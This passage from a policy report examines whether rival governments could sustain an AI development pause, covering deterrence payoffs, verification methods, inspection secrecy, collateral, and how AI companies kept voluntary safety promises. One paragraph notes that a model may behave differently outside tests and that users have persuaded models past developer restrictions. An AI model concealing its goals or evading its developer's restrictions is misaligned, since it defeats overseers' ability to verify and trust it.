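Discovery deters cheating only if the other government would then rather race than wait. In Gan's baseline, restarting gives that government an even share of control if it survives, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Restarting reduces its payoff by 0.6 through extra development and by 0.2 through extra risk to everything else it values. The threat to restart is credible because the gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8.

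In the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's simulations, the leader would not at first carry out a threat to restart the race, because racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart. At the baseline monitoring cost, an agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. The governments would need another way to sustain the pause for the first six months.

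Much lower danger doesn't solve the problem either. If a race carried a risk of 28 percent, the threat to restart it would be credible from the first day, but the governments would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement could last only about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 5.3 months.

Greater danger can weaken an agreement here, whereas it always helps in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model for companies. They assume a lone racer faces as much danger as two racers would, so a very high risk discourages the breach itself. A government has the strongest reason to cheat and rely on its rival's caution when it thinks it could race alone fairly safely but that two racers would probably destroy the world.

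Retaliation could also be more dangerous than the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie point out that parties to an agreement that relies only on verification would still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, they could put all of it into unsafe training at once.

### Why the response window shrinks

A pause in capability doesn't stop companies from building data centres. In Gan's baseline, computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. A secret programme that begins later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

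The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. After that it depends on its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows.

The table shows how much monitoring is necessary as the response window shrinks. The last column gives each government's payoff from the agreement after paying for that monitoring. The alternative, a joint race, is worth 1.0.

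| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, both governments would rather race than pay for better monitoring, even though it could still deter cheating. Gan sets out to test the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which has a five-year pause.

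Inspections that are fast enough at the start can also become too slow. If the follower cheats on the first day, a system that takes ten months to detect a breach leaves the leader two months to restart. If the follower cheats a year later, the same system detects the breach after the follower has overtaken the leader.

Changing the assumptions one at a time moves the last date at which the agreement can hold.

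| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

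The calculation for cheaper monitoring ends at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause because a breach that starts later could not succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

A leader that has moved its engineers to other work during a pause may find it hard to restart within a month, however good its inspectors are. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of START verification distinguished having time to counter a breach from collecting information and judging whether the breach was strategically important.

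Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. In the baseline, the follower does half as much for safety as the leader. If it matched the leader during a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe in the simulation would fall by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk that the governments expect under an agreement, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. This reduces the temptation to cheat and makes both sides willing to pay more for monitoring. Matching the leader's safety research still extends the agreement even if verifying that research makes monitoring up to 27 percent more expensive.

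A limit on new chips would address the problem more directly, because the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing during the pause. But the agreement would demand more of governments, which would have to give up chips that are also useful for ordinary AI services.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model's values for the payoffs and the resources that monitoring uses are hypothetical. The model also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn. The direction of the effect is more credible than any particular month, since it requires only that a later breach can use more computing power.

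Gan makes an even more important assumption, that the follower's breach succeeds once it overtakes the paused leader. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader but still loses the race. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and, because its research is much faster, reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first counted, the follower would have little reason to cheat, so its breach is worth deterring only if the follower could do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

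### Rivals that are nearly equal

A larger gap gives the leader more time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could not start at the baseline cost, but it could at half that cost, because a window of about 3.5 months would then be enough.

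Two countries with exactly equal capability have no such window, because whichever cheats is immediately ahead. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be to be decisive, and measures the lead by how far a full-speed programme would advance from the start.

| Lead needed to win, in months of full-speed progress | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Never |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
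| 18 | 22.8 |

Equal rivals can therefore keep a pause only if a short lead wouldn't decide the race. Anyone who thinks a few months' head start in superintelligence would be enough to dominate the world should expect such a pause to fail at these monitoring costs.

A clear leader creates a different problem because it probably expects to win more from a race. If the leader expects 55 percent of control instead of 50, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. So a wide gap gives the leader time to catch a cheat but may leave the follower with less reason to comply. Gan calculates the two effects separately, so we can't tell from the model what size of gap would be best.

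### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader can also reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

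The bargain can be self-enforcing. If the laggard starts the forbidden research, the leader stops sharing, and if the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume the race.

Money may not work as well as shared discoveries. A leader that promised yearly payments could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete, and the laggard would foresee this. If the leader paid everything in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

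When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. Suppose winning is worth 100 and the laggard would win a race with probability x. Its research in a race would also produce discoveries worth 10 to it, but cause accidents that do 5 in damage to each side. Racing is therefore worth 100x + 5 to the laggard. If the leader's discoveries are worth 30 to the laggard, it accepts them instead of racing when its chance of winning is at most 25 percent. The leader would lose 15 by sharing and 100x + 5 in a race, so it offers the bargain only when the laggard's chance is at least 10 percent.

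*The IAEA Solution* finds that neither side needs perfect monitoring. In the example, a laggard with a 15 percent chance of winning values the bargain at 30 and an open race at 20. If it accepts the shared discoveries and races in secret, it gets 30 + 15 − 5 = 40. By the same formula as before, a 50 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. The laggard can also partly check the leader by comparing what it receives with the products that the leader's companies sell.

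The bargain restrains only the lagging country. It could prevent a reckless race, but it would do little for someone who thinks nobody can yet control superintelligence, because the leader would still go on to build it. The lagging country would also have to accept that the leader will get there first, after which the leader might no longer need its restraint and could stop sharing. A Chinese government that thought an American superintelligence would end its independence would have no reason to accept, however generously the United States shared its discoveries in the meantime.

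The leader has to find discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but don't help much with the forbidden technology. That was difficult even with nuclear energy. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Finding such discoveries would probably be harder with AI, since a better way to train a model for medicine or engineering may also be a better way to train a superintelligence.

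## What can rivals check about each other's AI, and what stays hidden?

Gan's calculations leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Losing those secrets may harm a government more than the expense of monitoring. A government willing to pay to inspect its rival may therefore still refuse to let the rival's inspectors in.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this refusal as the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access. But the monitoring must reveal enough for a rival to catch cheating without revealing so much that the rival would gain by abandoning the agreement and using what it has learned.

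Take the earlier payoffs for a pause, in which joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each side and a joint race 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of catching it in time is at least 32 percent. Suppose that inspectors with access x, between 0 and 1, catch a breach in time with probability x. Suppose also that the secrets they pick up would raise their own government's payoff from a race by Kx. That government keeps the agreement as long as

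1.0 + Kx ≤ 2.5

If K is 3, access can go up to 50 percent, so any level between 32 and 50 percent satisfies both sides. If K is 6, the limit is 25 percent, and no level of access works. If inspectors learned nothing beyond what they came for (K = 0), full access would do no harm. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. (In their model, an agreement always saves the two sides the cost of an arms race or a war.)

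One historical case is the negotiation over ground-launched missiles in the 1980s. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, because inspectors at its missile factories would also have seen weapons that the treaty didn't cover. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might have studied American radar and stealth technology.

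In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They also designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so the new inspection plan was probably not the only reason they agreed. But the case shows how inspections that reveal less can make an agreement easier. If a sensor halves K from 6 to 3, an agreement becomes possible in the example, even though neither side has become more trustworthy.

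### Which AI activities could inspectors single out?

The technology being inspected partly determines how much inspectors see beyond what they came to check. Daley draws on two properties proposed by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to come across.

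| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles from about 1970 | Warships between the world wars |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants | Anti-satellite weapons |

Governments agreed on limits for battleships and nuclear fuel plants, but not for anti-satellite weapons. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. A nuclear fuel plant can supply a power station or a bomb, and only an inspector inside can tell which. But the inspector learns little about the rest of the country's military, so many governments accepted the visits. Anti-satellite weapons were harder for the superpowers to limit because many ordinary spacecraft could have served as weapons, and inspecting them would have exposed other military and commercial secrets.

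A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspectors. This separation and better satellites probably both helped. Vaynman and Volpe think the separation made the agreement possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasise the satellites.

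AI activities differ from one another almost as much as these weapons do.

| Activity | Telling permitted work from forbidden work | What an inspector might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Moderately hard | How a company trains models, and what else its chips do |
| Everyday use of AI | Very hard | The business of customers, companies and armies |
| Algorithmic research | Very hard | The research itself |

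A large training run is fairly visible because it needs so many chips and so much power, but as Daley points out, the same chips may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm the size of a run, an inspector might ask about the chips, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power for other uses.

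Everyday use of AI is harder to check because a model that helps a factory plan deliveries may also do so for an army. It is also so widespread that inspectors could hardly examine it without seeing a lot of private information.

Algorithmic research looks for better ways to build and train models. The same discovery may make a customer-service system cheaper and bring superintelligence closer. Fewer people do this research than use AI, so it is less a part of ordinary life. But companies would still worry about inspections, because inspectors would have to examine the research that the companies keep secret.

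Vaynman and Volpe group AI as a whole with anti-satellite weapons and expect efforts to control its military uses to fail. That seems right for everyday use but too pessimistic for the largest training runs. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. The weakness is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

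In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and a large Oxford-led group of colleagues estimated which AI agreements states could verify. The table gives their judgements.

| Agreement | If states began at once | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
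| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons remain difficult to check because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy counter them. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, even though they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume, for instance, that developers can train a model across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly get much more out of each chip.

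Satellites and spies would not be enough to check compliance with such rules, because the same chips can run almost any computation. An intelligence agency that discovered a breach might also keep quiet about it to protect its source.

Harack and colleagues therefore propose a system in which the developer helps to prove its own compliance:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre computes a short code from the data that the chips process, including the model and its software. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it prevents the developer from later passing off different data as the original.
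2. The developer sends the original data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and run the agreed tests.
4. Both sides see only the results, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes. Adding new features would take several years. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure what else the new features did. Simpler devices could instead be put in the network equipment around the chips. Older factories could make these under both sides' supervision, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

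Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme for a few key data centres might take about a year, and wider coverage one to three years of intense effort. But it isn't yet clear that anyone can build the neutral data centre securely enough. Each side would also have to trust test software that the other keeps partly secret, so the tests would need checking too.

That year of work does not seem to have begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the two countries could verify together. It still calls for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry, and notes that some methods are more mature than others. It aims to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and groups the methods into three complementary approaches: oversight-based,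 proof-based and infrastructure-based.

Oversight relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who report wrongdoing. Governments can organise it fairly quickly, but people can be unreliable, and some are spies. The CIA, for example, penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces partly because they might help the Americans overthrow him. He had stopped his forbidden weapons programmes by 1996, but his secrecy persuaded American officials that he still had something to hide.

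Like the codes above, proof relies on cryptography. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and withhold everything else. A cryptographic proof covers only the computers that take part, so it can't show that there are no others.

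Infrastructure, meaning the chips, networks and power supplies that AI needs, helps fill this gap. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production. Countries can therefore estimate how many of these chips a rival has. The more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for a secret project.

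But the count has to be nearly complete. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent. That leaves 500,000 unaccounted for, and in mid-2025 the largest models took only tens of thousands of chips to train. To rule out a hidden cluster of 50,000, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 percent and be confident that the country had no secret chip factory.

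Rivals can combine several imperfect verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. If each layer had an independent 10 percent chance of catching a breach in time, the six together would have a 47 percent chance. The combined chance would be lower if the same weakness affected several layers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also combines software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers, and warns that companies' self-reports do not replace outside checks.

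### Better analysis also reveals more secrets

Daley warns that improvements in monitoring technology can make a rival less willing to be monitored. Even if a laboratory reports only its total chip use, a series of reports may show the timing of its experiments. An analyst who combines them with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements may be able to work out when the next model is due. The laboratory's government also has to consider what a rival could later learn from the same data using more advanced AI.

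Better analysis can make an agreement impossible. In the earlier example, K was 3 and any access between 32 and 50 percent was acceptable. Suppose new software doubles the chance of catching a breach at each level of access, so that 16 percent access is enough. If the software also extracts four times as many useful secrets, K rises to 12 and the limit on access falls to 12.5 percent. That is below the 16 percent minimum, so no level of access is acceptable.

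Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. A government that fears espionage shares less, so its rival is less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of espionage.

His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement when the other side is a hostile state. Harack and colleagues also advise governments, even before any agreement exists, not to put AI data centres beside advanced weapons or other secret equipment, so that a later inspection of one doesn't expose the other.

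Early joint testing of verification methods might also help. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI developers and governments would have to work much faster, in short cycles, because the models and the ways of analysing them change quickly.

### What stays hidden

Even very good monitoring of chips and training runs would leave some important questions open, including whether a rival is keeping to a ban on dangerous research like the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose. A government can show inspectors what one team is working on, but it can hardly prove that no other team is doing the forbidden work. Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all the relevant people. Inspectors who tried would also see the ideas that companies most want to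 protect.

**The use of models inside a laboratory** is also hard to see. Customers can observe a company's products, but not what it does with its models internally. Counting busy chips doesn't help much, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to help design its next model. To tell the difference, inspectors might have to examine the research itself. Internal use can matter as much as training because, as Daley notes, reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run when they use more computing power on a problem.

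A developer may also claim that its model has certain goals, or would refuse certain requests. Tests can't fully confirm this, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that users have often persuaded models to do what their developers tried to prevent. A rival would also need evidence that nobody had altered the model after the tests, and that the developer had no other powerful model. Even complete access would not settle the matter, because an honest developer, who would know about any secret training run, may not know whether its own claim about a model's goals is true.

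The quality of safety work is hard to judge for a different reason. Outsiders can count a company's safety researchers and repeat its published experiments, but they can't easily tell whether it left out experiments that failed or whether it uses the published methods on its own models. This is a problem for the version of Gan's pause in which both sides do equal safety research. Good and bad research can cost the same, so equal spending may not make the two sides equally safe.

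Governments can learn more about companies at home. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law also gives public bodies the power to check companies' claims about risks and about how well their practices work. These checks may help Californians, but Chinese officials would still have to trust what American regulators report.

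Different remedies suit these hidden activities, and none removes the problem completely.

| Hidden matter | Most promising remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic research | Limit the chips available for experiments | Discoveries that require few chips |
| Use of models inside a laboratory | Seal records now and check them later | A lead gained before anybody checks |
| A model's goals | Seal a copy of the model for later tests | No test yet gives a reliable answer |
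| Quality of safety work | Let outsiders repeat the experiments | Unpublished failures and poor use of good research |

### Committing to a visible proxy

When an activity is easy to hide, rivals can promise to limit something visible that it requires. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear weapons. Turning fissile material into a bomb is a small job that a country could do at many military bases, but producing the material takes large plants, which are few and slow. A ban on production is therefore easier to check than a ban on building bombs, and it serves much the same purpose.

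Rivals could use computing power as a proxy for each other's AI work. It is a good proxy for large training runs but a weaker one for algorithmic research, because some discoveries need only small experiments. A limit on chips would still slow algorithmic research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Research also makes training compute a weaker proxy over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a fixed limit allows models that would have needed eight times as much at the start. The limit would have to halve every year to have the same effect, and it would soon restrict models that nobody had thought dangerous. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of what a model can do.

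Companies could shed light on how they use models internally by publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to share information about the trends and risks of automating AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that industry-wide figures would reveal little, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know them already. This is plausible, but an industry average can't show whether one company is breaking a promise. Figures for each company would make promises easier for a rival to check, but would also tell the rival more about that company's capabilities.

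Proxies are least useful for judging the quality of safety work. For example, a promise to employ a certain number of safety researchers is easy to check, but it is easy to keep without making any model safer.

### Checking after the event

The codes in Harack and colleagues' proposal also let rivals check each other's activity long after it happened. A laboratory could record which models it ran and for what purpose, give its rival only the codes for those records, and open the records at the neutral data centre a year later. This suits checks on a laboratory's internal use of models, because old records are less sensitive than current ones.

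The delay must be long enough for the secrets to lose most of their value, but short enough for the rival to respond to a breach. Suppose a laboratory's research secrets lose most of their value after eight months. At the start of Gan's pause, the response window is 12 months, so the two sides could open the records after eight months and still have four left to act. Two years into the pause, the window has shrunk to 5.7 months, so the records would still be too sensitive to open when the rival needed them. Daley similarly points out that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

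Sealed records could be especially useful for checking a model's goals. If a developer commits to an exact copy of a model today, inspectors could later examine that copy with tests not yet invented. That possibility would give a developer reason to be more careful about making claims it doubts. But the same tests might reveal more of the developer's secrets than it expected, which is a version of Daley's warning. The two sides would have to agree in advance on who could propose new tests and when to destroy the copy.

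None of this can reveal what the equipment never recorded, such as an idea that a researcher worked out on paper or a safety experiment that a company decided not to run.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest consider a promise that is even harder to check. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. Countries that didn't believe this might attack before the United States finished building the AI. Inspectors can't verify intentions, so Patell and Guest look for actions that would make the promise more believable.

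Spending money is a poor way for a government to show good faith. A government that secretly wanted to dominate its rivals would gain even more from their trust than a peaceful one, so it would be just as willing to pay. A public promise is a little better if breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But a state powerful enough not to need other countries might not care what they thought. The government that made the promise may also lose an election or change its mind once it has that power.

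A more promising idea is to put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Gan's payoffs for a pause show how far such collateral could go. Suppose that a government caught cheating loses chips worth V and also faces a joint race, while one that escapes detection gets the full gain from racing alone. If q is the chance of catching it in time, cheating doesn't pay when

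q(1.0 − V) + (1 − q)3.2 ≤ 2.5

| Chance of catching a breach in time (q) | Smallest sufficient collateral (V) |
|---|---|
| 32% | None |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 11.8 |

In the same model, survival and full control of the future are together worth only 5. Collateral can therefore make up for mediocre monitoring of training runs, but not for having almost no ability to detect violations, so it would do very little to enforce a promise about algorithmic research.

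Collateral suits Patell and Guest's own case better in one respect, because other countries would usually notice an attack. But a country strong enough for such an attack might be able to take its chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them first. It might also have become so rich that it no longer cared about them.

Another option is to build AI systems that can't threaten other countries or would refuse to help their owners do so. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how they want a model to behave. Anyone could read a published specification, but it would not prove that the model followed it, so rivals would still face the problem of verifying the model's goals. Even a model without dangerous abilities might contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without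 the same limits.

Changes to laws and institutions are easier to see. For example, Congress could require the president to consult it before ordering a first strike with weapons developed using AI. A determined president might ignore the law, but that would damage the president politically at home. A rival could also watch for any attempt to repeal it.

Patell and Guest think that no single measure of this kind would be enough to reassure a rival that felt sure the United States wanted to dominate it and would soon be able to. A rival less sure of this may need less reassurance. In the earlier example of a pause, the Americans were 70 percent confident that China would hold back and needed to be 74 percent confident, so a small piece of evidence about Chinese intentions could have made up the difference.

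## What have AI companies done with their voluntary safety promises?

A company's record can also be evidence of its intentions. The leading AI companies have promised many safety measures since 2023, and outsiders can check some of these promises against what the companies later did. If the earlier sorting is right, companies should mostly have kept the promises that also served their own interests, and dropped or weakened those that would have let a rival get ahead.

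### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included having testers attack their models to find flaws, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and publishing what their models could do. The White House set no penalties for breaking the promises and no way to monitor the companies.

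Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight promises into 30 smaller ones and gave each company a point for every smaller promise that its own published documents showed it was keeping by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and promise. They agreed on 76 percent, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The average company earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

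The table gives the results for some of the smaller promises. The last column, which is not from the study, applies the earlier test of whether keeping the promise serves the company.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 | Advertising |
| Report what its model should not be used for | 15 | Less blame for misuse |
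| Share information with other companies | 9 | Some, if they share in return |
| Test for every risk the promise names | 2 | Some, but the tests take time |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Goodwill |
| Run a programme to detect disloyal insiders | 1 | Protection for its weights |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Little |

Every company reported its model's abilities, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces. Promises that mostly helped other people did worse. But insider threats are an awkward case for the sorting, because a company that catches a thief protects its own property. Weight security as a whole had the lowest average of the eight promises, at 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit only the lower figure.)

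This is partly because the study measured what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Describing defences in detail helps thieves, so a company with good security may disclose nothing and score zero. Some companies also had little to guard, because several mainly used other developers' models and Meta let anyone download the weights of its own.

That excuse doesn't work for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where the average score was 34 percent and eight companies scored zero. These rewards only work if people know about them, so a company that published nothing probably offered nothing. They are cheap and help a company fix its product. Self-interest therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will keep even an easy promise. The company may be busy with other things, or it may prefer not to hear about flaws it would have to fix.

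The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already matched the first group's business better. If so, the promises required little change from the companies that scored best, and a high score is little evidence of whether signing changed anything.

### Seoul and Beijing

None of the White House promises obliged a company to hold back a model that proved too dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further by agreeing to set risk thresholds they would not cross and to explain what they would do if they reached one. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could also change them.

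Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety promises at home. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds strong similarities between the Chinese and Seoul texts. Both groups promised to test for severe threats, be open about what their models could and couldn't do, and create teams responsible for safety. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and on the safety of models that anyone can download.

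The Seoul text focuses on thresholds at which a company would have to change course. Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have found these thresholds too restrictive when they wanted AI to help the economy. If so, then as the sorting predicts, the Chinese companies adopted the measures a careful developer would want anyway and left out the one most likely to slow them down.

The Chinese promises may be less voluntary than they look. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Earlier recommendations from that alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. A company that expects the state to turn a promise into law has an extra reason to keep it, though Western rivals can't tell how strong that reason is.

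### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central promise was that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic made this promise without requiring anything from rivals, though keeping it could slow the company a great deal.

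Anthropic kept the early, less demanding parts of its safety policy. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading it to build better filters, and reports that it could do so alone without an unreasonable burden. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

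Anthropic had some small lapses and changed some of its rules. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In the same month that it activated the third level, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are convincing, but it was deciding for itself what its promise meant.

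On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

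In the notation of the earlier games, Anthropic was claiming that S is lower than R, even for a company that cares only about everyone's safety. That rules out a unilateral measure, but the game could still be either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Semafor reports that an executive gave *TIME* the commercial version of the claim, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

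Anthropic gave three further reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

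The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own list includes keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse, researching better security, recording and analysing all important development work, and publishing risk reports on its models every three to six months. The industry list includes security against the strongest states and a strong argument that the most capable models will not cause a catastrophe. The policy splits security between the lists by degree, much as the square-root model split safety spending into units that each side wants for itself and units that require an agreement.

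Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why other companies should promise what Anthropic would not. The critics have a good point about timing, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause. The promise therefore never restrained the company when restraint would have required a sacrifice.

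In Anthropic's defence, a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly, because rivals and governments then know it no longer applies. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly continued its germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them conditional on what competitors do.

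| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue this strongly | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
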